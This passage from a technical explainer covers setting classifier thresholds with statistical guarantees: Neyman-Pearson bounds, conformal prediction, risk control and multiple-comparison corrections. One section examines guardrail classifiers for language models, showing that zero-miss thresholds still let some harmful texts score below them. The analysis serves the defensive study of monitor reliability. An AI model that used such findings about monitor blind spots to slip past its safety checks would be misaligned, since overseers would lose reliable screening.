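With δ = 5%, a target miss rate of 10% gives r = 5 (k = 96 in the paper's numbering). The offset is the fifth value on the team's list, 0.7, the same offset the mixed-set rule gave for a joint rate of 1%. The two targets are equivalent because 10% of the sample is unsafe. In both calculations, about ten calibration examples should lie beyond the target quantile, and the failure chances are close, at 2.4% for the unsafe set and 2.9% for the mixed set. Halving the target miss rate to 5% gives r = 2, which raises the offset to 1.6, and the classifier then accepts only one of the 100 unsafe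 examples.

### What changes without the safe examples

The two rules agree here only because the sample happened to contain 100 unsafe inputs. If 50 of the 1,000 had been unsafe, the mixed-set rule would still have used r = 5 and accepted four of them, or 8%. The umbrella rule with α = 10% would have used r = 2 and accepted one. With 200 unsafe inputs, the mixed-set rule would again have accepted four, and the umbrella rule would have accepted twelve.

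Safe examples have no effect on the umbrella threshold after the classifier is trained, so adding safe inputs from an archive can't loosen it. The bound on the miss rate also still holds if the proportion of unsafe inputs changes, as long as the distribution of those inputs stays the same.

The team can therefore seek out unsafe examples. The screening clinic, where 0.3% of people have the disease, would have to test about 33,000 people at random to find 100 patients. With the umbrella algorithm, it can instead take 100 known patients from hospital records, but they must resemble the patients it will screen. People already in hospital may be sicker and easier to detect, and a threshold set on them would then miss too many early cases.

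The procedures also differ when unsafe examples are scarce. With four unsafe examples in 1,000, the mixed-set rule accepts every input. The umbrella rule has no valid rank, because even a threshold that rejects all four has up to a 66% chance of missing the target at α = 10%. The team must then find more unsafe examples or relax α or δ. Until then, only rejecting every input is certain to meet the target.

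Real medical data sets can have too few unsafe examples for this method. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) discusses a lung cancer data set with 181 patients, of whom 31 have mesothelioma. Limiting missed mesotheliomas to 5% with 95% confidence would require 59 mesothelioma examples outside the training set, nearly twice as many as the whole data set contains. For such cases, the paper gives another threshold, which assumes that both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. This allows the score's upper quantile to be estimated from its mean and variance, with no minimum sample size. But the guarantee then depends on the Gaussian assumption, which is hard to confirm with 31 patients.

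### Thresholds without a margin

Tong and colleagues tested more common ways of setting a threshold in a simulation where they knew the true miss rate. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with each point equally likely to come from either class. Both classes were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, with the protected class centred at 0 and the other at 2. Each point's value served as its score, so no classifier had to be trained. The target miss rate was 5%.

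For each data set, the first method chose the lowest threshold at which the classifier accepted at most 5% of the protected examples. The true miss rate was above 5% in about half of the data sets, which is roughly what the binomial tail predicts. With 500 protected examples, the method accepts 25, so r = 26 and B(25; 500, 0.05) is 55%.

The second method, five-fold cross-validation, also failed about half the time. It split the protected examples into five groups, measured the miss rate in each and averaged the results. Cross-validation helps when a model might have memorized its training data, but here there was no model to train. Averaging over five equal groups just gives the miss rate of the whole set.

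With δ = 5%, the umbrella algorithm kept the true miss rate below the target in at least 95% of the data sets. For 500 protected examples, its rule allows 16 misses instead of 25.

A separate test set doesn't remove the need for a margin either. In another simulation with the same two distributions, the authors chose each classifier's threshold from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the two error rates against each other at every threshold. They computed each curve on fresh test data and picked a threshold with a measured miss rate of at most 5%. About 30% of the classifiers still had a true miss rate above 5%.

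In *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found higher failure rates with real data. They represented each molecule's structure as a tensor, an array of numbers with several dimensions, and classified the molecules, for example as mutagenic or harmless. Existing neural networks for such data exceeded the chosen error level in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high. Adding the umbrella algorithm's threshold step kept the error at that level on four biochemical data sets. They also warn against controlling the miss rate only on average over calibration sets, since the actual rate can then have around a 50% chance of exceeding the target.

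### The cost in false alarms

The umbrella algorithm puts no limit on how many safe inputs the classifier rejects. Tong and colleagues illustrate the possible consequences with data from the Early Warning Project, which assesses the risk of mass atrocities around the world. The data contain 6,365 observations described by 32 variables. For 60 of these observations, a state-led mass killing began in the following year. A classifier trained to minimize total errors could miss nearly all of these 60 and still be right 99% of the time.

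Random forests did best of the three kinds of classifier compared. The paper suggests that a forecaster who wants false alarms in at most 40% of the peaceful cases could reasonably set the target miss rate at 20%, with 90% confidence. In a data set with the same make-up, those limits would allow 12 missed mass killings and about 2,500 false alarms.

The guarantee is weak partly because there are few events. Half of the 60 are used for training, leaving 30 for the threshold, and at 90% confidence 30 examples cannot support a target below about 7.4%. The data also span about 50 years, so successive observations of one country are probably related. The algorithm requires independence within each class, and these data probably do not meet that requirement.

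Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, found a similar imbalance in COMPAS, a data set about whether criminal defendants reoffend. They ran the umbrella algorithm on 1,000 random partitions of the data with a target error of 25% for the protected class. The error in that class was typically below 25%, but the error in the other class was well above it. When two classes overlap this much, there may be no single threshold that keeps both errors low.

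Their solution uses two thresholds and lets the classifier abstain on inputs between them. The method limits the error rate in each class, counting only the inputs that receive a decision, and both limits hold simultaneously with a chosen confidence. On COMPAS, both error rates were typically below 25%. A person or a further test must deal with the undecided cases, so the method suits a clinic better than a car that must brake immediately.

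### Ordered classes

Many problems have more than two ordered classes, such as severe, mild and no disease. The worrying error is placing someone in a less serious class than their true one. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents an R package that limits this error separately for each class except the least serious.

The umbrella rule sets the threshold for the most serious class without changes. The package assigns higher scores to more serious cases, so it counts from the smallest score and gives the bound directly as B(k − 1; n, α). Its k is therefore the r used here.

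The next threshold depends on the first, because a mild case is classified as "no disease" only if it falls below both. The algorithm therefore applies the rank rule only to the mild examples below the first threshold, with a larger α. If they make up half of all mild cases, a 5% target for the whole class becomes a 10% target for this half. The algorithm adds a margin to its estimate of this share and reserves part of δ for the chance that the estimate is still too low.

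### Missing no known unsafe example

The strictest rank is r = 1. The team sets its offset to the largest boundary offset on its list, 2.1, and the classifier rejects all 100 known unsafe inputs. It may still accept others. For r = 1 the failure chance is simply (1 − α)ⁿ, which with n = 100 gives:

| Miss rate | Chance that the true rate is higher |
|---|---|
| 1% | 37% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 3% | 4.8% |

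If there are zero misses among 100 independent examples, we can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most about 3%. The same data are not enough to claim a limit of 1% at that confidence, even though the true miss rate averages about 1% over calibration draws.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut for this calculation from drug trials, the "rule of 3". If none of n patients suffers a particular side effect, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from solving (1 − α)ⁿ = 0.05, since −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The rule assumes that the drug, or classifier, was fixed before the test, but a team chooses a zero-miss threshold to produce no misses on the same examples used to test it. The lemma accounts for that choice and gives the same 3%.

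In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) use a zero-miss threshold for guardrail classifiers, which screen a language model's inputs or outputs. They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each scores text between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more harmful text. This "pessimistic threshold" is the lowest score among 100 harmful evaluation texts, and it corresponds to the largest boundary offset.

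| Classifier | Pessimistic threshold | Benign texts flagged, out of 100 | Lowest score among 10,000 harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.13 | 59 | 0.070 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 83 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 3 | 0.003 |

The paper describes the threshold as a "zero-miss safety guarantee on the observed dataset", which is correct for the 100 texts. The last column shows that the guarantee does not extend to the larger collection, where every classifier scored at least one harmful text below its threshold. This alone would be consistent with a miss rate of 3%, which would allow about 300 misses in 10,000. The paper reports that several harmful texts scored far too low, but does not give the number.

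Kezins and colleagues do not claim a 3% miss rate, and they do not describe their sampling in enough detail to support one. They kept the evaluation texts separate from training by using another data set to train. But the claim would also require the 100 evaluation texts to be independent draws from the population it covers. They took these texts from a collection called ToxiGen and do not explain how they selected them.

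The selection matters because a hundred consecutive ToxiGen records might cover only a group or two, while a random draw would cover the whole collection. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 toxic and benign statements about 13 minority groups. For each group, they prompted it with one set of toxic example sentences and one set of benign ones. For some statements, they also steered GPT-3 towards text that would fool a toxicity classifier. Statements from the same set of prompts can resemble each other closely.

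A random draw would justify the 3% claim for ToxiGen's toxic statements. Their labels come from the prompts given to GPT-3, but human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked to be hate speech, so label errors would raise the limit for truly hateful statements only to about 3.1%. The claim would still not cover the harmful messages that people send to a chatbot, which may differ a lot from statements GPT-3 wrote about minorities in 2022.

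Another result in the guardrail paper casts doubt on the 3% figure for the Llama classifier, even within ToxiGen. The paper fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the classifier's internal representations of the 10,000 harmful texts, and this model implies that 20% of harmful texts score below the threshold of 0.80. If so, the chance that 100 randomly chosen harmful texts would all score at least 0.80 is about 2 in 10 billion. Either the 100 texts are not a random sample of the same population, or the Gaussian model fits badly. A bad fit seems more likely, because the model for Llama had to ignore correlations between the features. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score below 0.80 would show which explanation is right.

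## How many examples to collect and how strong a guarantee to ask for

A threshold that rejects every known unsafe example (r = 1) has a lower chance of failure than any other rank. If even that threshold misses the target too often, the calibration set is below its minimum size. Above the minimum, extra examples mainly reduce the number of safe inputs the classifier has to reject.

### The smallest usable set

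With n unsafe examples, the failure chance at r = 1 is (1 − α)ⁿ. Requiring it to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

Rounded up, the formula gives these minimum numbers of unsafe examples:

| Target miss rate α | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 132 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 270 |
| 2% | 114 | 149 | 228 | 684 |
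| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

The preprint by Tong and colleagues gives the same formula and the same value of 59 for α = δ = 5%, but it swaps the next two values, listing 45 for α = 10% and δ = 5%, and 29 for α = 5% and δ = 10%. Collecting 45 examples in the first case only wastes effort, but collecting 29 in the second is dangerous, because the chance of exceeding a 5% miss rate is then at least 23%, not 10%.

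For small α, the minimum number of examples is about ln(1/δ) ÷ α. Halving the target miss rate α doubles the number of examples needed, while cutting the failure chance δ from 5% to one in a million multiplies it by only 4.6.

The table counts only unsafe examples, and a team may have to label many more inputs to find them. If 10% of inputs are unsafe, a random sample of 590 contains 59 unsafe ones on average, and the team would need around 720 inputs to be 95% sure of getting at least 59. A team that wants a separate guarantee for each of several groups, such as braking on dry roads and on icy roads, needs the minimum number of unsafe examples in each group.

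The same formula works for the joint rate if n is the total number of calibration inputs and ε replaces α. A joint target of 1% at 95% confidence needs at least 299 inputs.

At the minimum size, the classifier has to reject every unsafe calibration example. For α = δ = 5%, the rank can rise to 2 with 93 unsafe examples, to 3 with 124, to 4 with 153 and to 5 with 181.

### An explicit formula for larger sets

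For planning, a formula that gives n directly can be handier than a search for the largest valid r. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* supplies the starting point. If the engineer discards m examples, meaning that the classifier still accepts them, the binomial condition holds whenever

n ≥ (1/ε) · (m + L + √(2mL)), where L = ln(1/δ)

Carlevaro and colleagues use a version in which the number of discarded examples grows with n. They set r = ⌈βεn⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and β is a number between 0 and 1. An average sample contains εn examples beyond the target quantile, so β is the share of these that the classifier may accept. Substituting m = βεn turns the condition above into a quadratic inequality in √(εn), and solving it gives

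n ≥ (κ/ε) · ln(1/δ), where κ = ((√β + √(2 − β)) ÷ (√2 · (1 − β)))²

At β = 0.5, κ is 7.464, which the paper rounds up to 7.47. This gives the shortcut from the mixed-set procedure, r = ⌈εn/2⌉, with n ≥ (7.47/ε) · ln(1/δ). Coming closer to the target takes more examples. κ is about 3 at β = 0.25, 31 at β = 0.75 and 200 at β = 0.9, so using 90% of the allowance takes about 27 times as many examples as using half of it.

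The next table compares this rule with the exact binomial tail:

| ε | δ | n from the formula | r from the formula | Largest valid r at that n | Smallest n with any valid r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | one in a million | 10,320 | 52 | 59 | 1,375 |
| 5% | one in a million | 2,064 | 52 | 60 | 270 |
| 10% | one in a million | 1,032 | 52 | 60 | 132 |
| 1% | 5% | 2,238 | 12 | 15 | 299 |

The formula is safe but stricter than necessary. In the first row, the true failure chance at r = 52 is about 8 in a billion, more than a hundred times lower than requested. A team that has already collected 10,320 inputs can use r = 59 and accept seven more unsafe calibration examples under the same guarantee.

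The sample sizes in the 2023 paper's synthetic example don't come from this formula, although Carlevaro and colleagues cite it as the source. With δ at one in a million, they report using between 146 points for ε = 0.5 and 7,261 for ε = 0.01. The formula, with the constant 7.47, would give 207 and about 10,320. Carlevaro and colleagues probably used the earlier inequality with m fixed at 30, a form that Mammarella and colleagues also use, because it gives both published numbers exactly. Discarding 30 points keeps the guarantee valid. But combining 7,261 points with r = ⌈εn/2⌉ gives r = 37 and a failure chance of about 1.4 in a million, slightly above the limit.

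### What a strict target costs in safe inputs

How many safe inputs a strict threshold rejects depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. This is easy to calculate for the simulation by Tong and colleagues, where scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for unsafe inputs and at 2 for safe ones.

Someone who knew both distributions could set the threshold exactly. For a miss rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.645, the value that 5% of unsafe scores exceed. It is 0.355 below the mean of the safe scores, so the classifier accepts about 64% of safe inputs. For other miss rates the ideal threshold gives:

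| Miss rate | Safe inputs accepted |
|---|---|
| 10% | 76% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 2% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 14% |

Lowering the miss rate from 5% to 1% means rejecting 27 more of every 100 safe inputs. A better classifier would help more than any refinement of the calibration. If the two means were 3 apart instead of 2, the ideal threshold would accept 91% of safe inputs at a 5% miss rate and 75% at 1%.

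A team that has only a calibration set loses further safe inputs to the margin. The table below uses the least strict valid rank for α = δ = 5% and shows the result in the median calibration draw:

| Unsafe examples | Rank r | True miss rate | Safe inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1 | 1.2% | 39% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.7% | 45% |
| 500 | 17 | 3.3% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 39 | 3.9% | 59% |
| Distributions known | – | 5% | 64% |

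With 59 examples, the minimum for the guarantee, the share of safe inputs accepted is 25 percentage points lower than with the ideal threshold. Increasing the set to 500 examples recovers most of that loss, and doubling it to 1,000 recovers little more. At the minimum size, the share also varies widely between calibration sets because the threshold depends on a single extreme example. In the middle 90% of calibration draws, the share ranges from 13% to 64%.

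With real data the team doesn't know the distributions, but it can estimate the trade-off from labelled safe examples kept out of training. Tong and colleagues plot this trade-off as an "NP-ROC band". For each rank, they calculate an upper limit on the miss rate at confidence 1 − δ, and lower and upper limits on the share of safe inputs accepted. The limits for a rank hold if the user fixed that rank in advance. In one example, they classified tumour samples from 498 patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, of whom 176 were at high risk. They concluded from the bands that a 10% limit on missed high-risk patients, at 90% confidence, was reasonable for two of their three classifiers.

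### Guarantees that hold on average

A weaker kind of guarantee needs fewer examples and rejects fewer safe inputs. Suppose a new unsafe input joins the team's 100 unsafe examples. If all 101 come independently from the same population, the new one is equally likely to take any position in the sorted list. The classifier accepts it if it lands in one of the top r positions, which has probability r ÷ 101. To keep this probability at or below α, the team takes

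r = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For α = 10% this gives r = 10.

This method is split conformal prediction, the basic form with a separate calibration set, restricted to the unsafe class. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes the restriction as class-conditional calibration. The classifier marks an input safe when "unsafe" is not among the input's plausible labels.

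For one fixed calibration set, the true miss rate may be higher or lower than r ÷ 101. We can assign each unsafe input the fraction of unsafe inputs that look safer than it does. For continuous scores, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however good the classifier is. The true miss rate at rank r is the r-th smallest of n such fractions, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and n − r + 1. Its mean is r ÷ (n + 1), and the chance that it exceeds α is the same binomial tail as before, B(r − 1; n, α).

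The table below compares the two rules for the team's 100 unsafe examples and a 10% target. Its last row uses the two Gaussian distributions from above.

| | Average rule (r = 10) | 95% confidence (r = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true miss rate | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| Chance that it exceeds 10% | 45% | 2.4% |
| Chance that it exceeds 15% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| Safe inputs accepted, median draw | 76% | 63% |

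Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, simulated the same situation for models that predict a number with an interval around it. They used 100 calibration points to set intervals meant to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. The intervals contained it less than 90% of the time in around 46% of calibration draws, and less than 86% of the time in around 10%. The authors work on aircraft design, where a data set can be large overall but contain few points for any one region of the surface. They propose choosing a minimum coverage and a confidence, then using the Beta distribution to find the rank. They present the guarantee as new, though it is essentially the tolerance limit that Wilks introduced in 1941.

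More examples narrow the spread. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance under the average rule is about α(1 − α) ÷ (n + 2). At α = 10%, the standard deviation is 3 percentage points with 100 examples and just under 1 with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends about 1,000 calibration points because coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%. For a miss rate, all 1,000 would have to be unsafe examples, ten times what the team has. The recommendation is also less suited to a stricter target, since at α = 1% the standard deviation with 1,000 examples is 0.3 points, almost a third of the target.

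Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues show that the two rules converge as the calibration set grows. With 10,000 unsafe examples and α = 10%, the average rule gives r = 1,000 and the 95% rule gives r = 951, so the thresholds are nearly the same. Under the average rule, the share of unsafe inputs marked safe still exceeds α for about half of all calibration sets drawn, but rarely by more than half a percentage point.

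### Adding a confidence level to conformal prediction

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how the conformal method can give a guarantee for a single calibration set. Vovk called this property training-conditional validity because it holds with the data already fixed. Later papers often call it calibration-conditional coverage, and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes it as an increasingly popular line of work.

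Vovk's result says that a conformal predictor run at a nominal error level a keeps its true error at or below a larger level E, with confidence 1 − δ, if

B(⌊a(n + 1)⌋ − 1; n, E) ≤ δ

Since ⌊a(n + 1)⌋ is the rank r that the average rule would choose for a, this is the familiar binomial condition. For continuous scores, the condition is necessary and sufficient. The team can therefore use ordinary conformal software and set a lower error rate. With 100 unsafe examples, a nominal level of 5% gives r = 5, which keeps the true miss rate at or below 10% with more than 97% confidence.

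Vovk also gives a simpler condition, derived from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. It requires E to be at least a + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n). For n = 100 and δ = 5%, the square root alone is 12 percentage points, so no nominal level satisfies the condition for a 10% target. The simpler condition needs at least 150 unsafe examples for a 10% target and about 15,000 for a 1% target, while the exact condition needs 29 and 299.

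Some conformal methods reuse the training data instead of setting aside a calibration set, but *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that comparable finite-sample results were known only for the split version.

### Errors that come in degrees

An unsafe input is either accepted or rejected, but some errors are matters of degree. A program that outlines a tumour in a scan may miss 5% of it or 60%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the average guarantee to such cases. Their method assigns each example a loss that never exceeds some maximum B and never rises as the setting becomes stricter. In the notation used here, it picks the smallest offset for which

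(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

Adding B to the total assumes that the next input will have the maximum loss. If we could use the next input's real loss instead, the offset we chose would keep the average loss over all n + 1 inputs at or below α. Any of these inputs is equally likely to be the new one, so the new input's expected loss would also be at most α. The real loss is never more than B, so the offset we choose using B is at least as strict, and a stricter offset can't increase the loss.

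If the loss is 1 for an accepted unsafe example and 0 for a rejected one, the rule allows 9 misses among 100 unsafe examples at α = 10%, which again gives r = 10. The rule also gives r = 10 for the joint rate with 1,000 mixed inputs and ε = 1%, and the true joint rate then exceeds 1% in 46% of calibration draws.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut. The loss was the fraction of polyp pixels missed, and the target was 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on another 781, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits. Many splits must therefore have had a loss above 10%, which the guarantee allows.

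Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if stricter settings can increase the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum B, whatever the target. The method therefore can't be applied directly to the share of accepted inputs that are unsafe. Keeping that share at or below α is the same as keeping an average loss at or below zero, where an accepted unsafe input counts 1 − α, an accepted safe input counts −α and a rejected input counts 0. A stricter offset can increase this loss, because rejecting a previously accepted safe input raises its loss from −α to 0.

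One suggested repair is to replace each loss with the largest value it takes at that offset or any stricter one. This is useless for the unsafe share because it sets the loss of every safe input to zero. Accepting safe inputs then no longer lowers the total loss, and the rule ends up rejecting everything. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) offers a more promising approach. It replaces the condition with a stability requirement, roughly that leaving out one example should change the result very little.

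Graded losses can also have a guarantee with a stated confidence. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) describe both kinds of guarantee in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, for monitors of a language model's output. For the stronger kind, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the average loss at each threshold and choose the most permissive threshold whose limit meets the target. They use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which handles any loss between 0 and 1, but the binomial tail gives a tighter limit for yes-or-no errors. With the team's 100 unsafe examples, a 10% target and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound allows three misses and the binomial tail allows four.

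### The conformal safety region

Carlevaro and colleagues connected their scalable classifiers to conformal prediction in their 2024 paper. They use an input's boundary offset ρ̄ to score how badly a candidate label fits the input. The score is −ρ̄ for "safe" and ρ̄ for "unsafe", so "unsafe" gets a high score when the input is far on the safe side.

The procedure computes the score of the true label for every calibration input, both safe and unsafe. It sorts these scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the cut-off s. A label is plausible for a new input if its score is at most s. The conformal safety region contains the inputs for which "safe" is the only plausible label. With the offset ρ = |s|, the classifier marks the same inputs as safe, apart from those exactly on the region's edge.

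The proof that this region bounds the joint rate takes three steps:

1. If an input is unsafe and lies in the region, "unsafe" is not a plausible label for it.
2. Its true label is therefore missing from its set of plausible labels.
3. Conformal prediction guarantees that the true label is missing with probability at most ε, averaged over calibration draws.

The bound can be loose because the third step counts every missing label, including those of safe inputs, so both kinds of error share one allowance of ε. In the running example with ε = 1%, the cut-off is the tenth-largest of the 1,000 scores. Suppose exactly six safe inputs are far enough on the unsafe side to score above 0.9. The team's unsafe examples have boundary offsets of 2.1, 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.7 and so on, so the tenth-largest score is 0.9 and the classifier accepts only three unsafe examples. The average rule for the joint rate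 alone would accept nine. The conformal region is then stricter than the 95% rule, which uses an offset of 0.7, although the conformal guarantee holds only on average.

Because the offset is ρ = |s|, a more lenient target can produce a stricter classifier. If the fraction of calibration inputs on the wrong side of the original boundary is below ε, s is negative, and raising ε further makes |s| larger. Carlevaro and colleagues' statement that the region shrinks as ε gets smaller is therefore true only while ε is below the classifier's ordinary error rate. Since |s| is never negative, the method also can't accept anything that the original classifier rejected.

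The paper's worked example contradicts its definition of the offset as |s|. For a support vector machine with ε = 5%, it reports a cut-off of 2.8113 and an offset of −2.8113, although |s| is +2.8113. The negative number is the score of the label "safe" at the edge of the region, and it seems to have been copied in place of the offset. In code, an offset of +2.8113 accepts only inputs on which the classifier is confident, whereas −2.8113 also accepts all the inputs for which both labels are plausible, which the method is supposed to keep out.

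### Which guarantee to ask for

An average guarantee suits an organization that calibrates many times and cares about the overall miss rate. If 200 clinics each draw their own calibration set of 100 patients and use r = 10, some will miss 13% of their patients and others 7%, but across clinics of similar size the overall rate will be close to 10%. This works only if the calibration sets are independent. If a manufacturer calibrates once and ships the same offset to all 200 clinics, there is a 45% chance that the miss rate is above the target at all of them.

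A guarantee with a stated confidence is the better choice in that situation, and also for a team that has promised a regulator that the miss rate is below a fixed limit. Schirmer and colleagues recommend this stronger guarantee when a single violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration examples.

When unsafe examples are scarce, the average guarantee may be the only one available. It needs at least 1/α − 1 unsafe examples, which is 9 for a target of 10%, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. A guarantee with 95% confidence needs 29, 59 and 299, about three times as many. With only the minimum number of examples for the average guarantee, the rule exceeds its target on nearly 40% of calibration sets, even though it rejects every unsafe example in them.

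A team can compare ranks before choosing a guarantee, because each rank has both a mean miss rate and a probability of exceeding a given limit. With 100 unsafe examples, r = 7 has a mean miss rate of 6.9%, and its miss rate exceeds 10% in about 12% of draws. A team that finds r = 5 too strict and r = 10 too risky could reasonably choose r = 7, as long as it fixes the rank before it sees how many safe inputs each offset would mark safe.

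## Comparing several classifiers or offsets on the same calibration data

The rules so far assume that a team calibrates only one trained classifier. Most teams have several, because they don't know the best training settings, called hyperparameters, in advance. Suppose the team in the running example trains 27 versions, calibrates each on the same 1,000 inputs with r = 5, and deploys the one that accepts the most safe inputs. Each offset on its own has a 2.9% chance of breaking the 1% target, but the deployed one may have a much higher chance.

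An offset that is too lax by chance also accepts more safe inputs, so the team's selection rule is more likely to pick it. The chance that at least one offset misses the target would be about 54% if the 27 classifiers made unrelated mistakes, and 2.9% if they were all identical. For real versions of one model, the chance is somewhere in between, and the team can't easily tell where.

### Dividing the failure chance among the candidates

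The usual repair is the union bound, also called Bonferroni's inequality: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, however the events are related. Carlevaro and colleagues apply it to a list of m classifiers fixed before calibration. They use the same rank r for every classifier and require

m · B(r − 1; n, ε) ≤ δ

With 27 candidates, the left side is 1.3% at r = 2 and 7.2% at r = 3, so r falls from 5 to 2. Each classifier's offset is now the second-largest boundary offset on its own list, and each accepts one unsafe calibration example instead of four. For n = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, the number of candidates affects the rank as follows:

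| Candidates m | Largest valid rank r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2–4 | 4 |
| 5–18 | 3 |
| 19–104 | 2 |
| 105–1,158 | 1 |
| more | none |

The same correction works for the miss rate. With 100 unsafe examples and a 10% target, comparing 27 candidates again reduces the rank from 5 to 2. A rank of r = 3 narrowly fails, because it bounds the probability of failure across all 27 candidates at 5.3%, just above the 5% limit.

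A larger calibration set can make up for the loss, and the required size grows only with the logarithm of m, the number of candidates. Under the explicit formula with r = ⌈εn/2⌉, one candidate needs about 2,240 inputs and 27 need about 4,700. Going from 27 to 2,700 candidates would require only another 3,440 inputs.

If the guarantee covers all the offsets simultaneously, the team can choose among them by any criterion. Carlevaro and colleagues choose the classifier that accepts the most safe calibration inputs. This uses the same data twice, but the guarantee still holds because, with probability at least 1 − δ, every offset on the list meets the target. The team could also choose the fastest classifier or the one whose errors seem least serious.

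The theorem as printed is weaker than this argument needs. Because "for all k" is outside the outer probability, the guarantee applies to each classifier separately and would hold without the factor m. Bonferroni's inequality proves the stronger version, in which the guarantee holds for all the classifiers at once, so the method is sound.

The paper's illustration uses 27 support vector data descriptions, one for each combination of three regularization parameter values and nine class weights. The calibration set has 2,064 points, the size that the formula gives for one classifier at ε = 5% and δ = one in a million. This is also enough for all 27, because at the formula's rank, r = 52, 27 times the binomial tail is about 0.13 in a million, which is below δ.

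The correction protects only the error rate. If the winning classifier accepts 760 of the 900 safe calibration inputs, its true acceptance rate for safe inputs is probably a little below 84%, because the team picked it for having the highest count. An unbiased estimate of that rate requires fresh data.

### Spending data on the choice instead

A team can avoid the correction by using one part of its data to choose a classifier and the other part to calibrate it. The second part wasn't used to make the choice, so the rule for a single classifier applies. The table compares the options for 1,000 inputs, ε = 1% and δ = 5%. The last column is r ÷ (n + 1), the average true joint rate of a classifier calibrated at that rank.

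| Use of the 1,000 inputs | Rank r | Average joint rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier, all inputs for calibration | 5 of 1,000 | 0.50% |
| 27 classifiers, all inputs, union bound | 2 of 1,000 | 0.20% |
| 27 classifiers, 500 to choose and 500 to calibrate | 2 of 500 | 0.40% |
| 27 classifiers, 200 to choose and 800 to calibrate | 4 of 800 | 0.50% |

Splitting looks better here because its higher average joint rate means a less strict offset under the same guarantee. But it makes the choice of classifier worse. A sample of 200 contains about 20 unsafe inputs, and at a joint rate of 0.5% the classifier accepts just one of them, so the comparison of 27 candidates depends on one or two such inputs. With four candidates or fewer, the union bound allows r = 4 on the full set, and I expect most teams to prefer that to splitting.

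*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on a small calibration set. Its system translates a language model's answers to maths problems into Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and accepts an answer when the proofs cover enough of the model's sampled solutions. Three cut-offs define "enough", and a grid of their values gave 125 settings. The target was that at most 15% of accepted answers be wrong, with 95% confidence. With 151 calibration problems, the union bound certified no setting on any of 20 random partitions of the data. When the setting was chosen on a separate development set, it was certified on 12 of the 20 partitions.

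The minimum sample sizes explain most of this gap. Even with no wrong answers, the union bound over 125 settings requires 49 accepted problems, while a single setting requires 19. The system accepted about 32 of 151 problems (21%). The comparison also favours the split somewhat, because the union bound did not use the development set. A better translator helped more than either statistical method. It raised the share of problems for which Lean could prove an answer from 28% to 79%, and the union bound then succeeded on 17 of 20 partitions.

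### Clopper–Pearson limits

Bourigault and colleagues state their rule as an upper confidence limit on an error rate. The limit dates from a 1934 paper by C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson. If a classifier makes k errors on n independent examples, the Clopper–Pearson upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is the rate q that solves

B(k; n, q) = δ

At any error rate above q, the probability of k or fewer errors would be below δ. Statistical software usually computes q as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If k = n, the limit q is 1.

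The tail B(k; n, q) falls as q rises, so the limit is at or below a target ε exactly when B(k; n, ε) ≤ δ. With k = r − 1, this is the binomial rule for choosing the rank. In the running example, four accepted unsafe inputs out of 1,000 give a 95% limit of 0.91% on the joint rate, and five give 1.05%, so the maximum allowed is again four. With m candidates, the team computes each limit at confidence 1 − δ/m.

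### Testing a list of candidates

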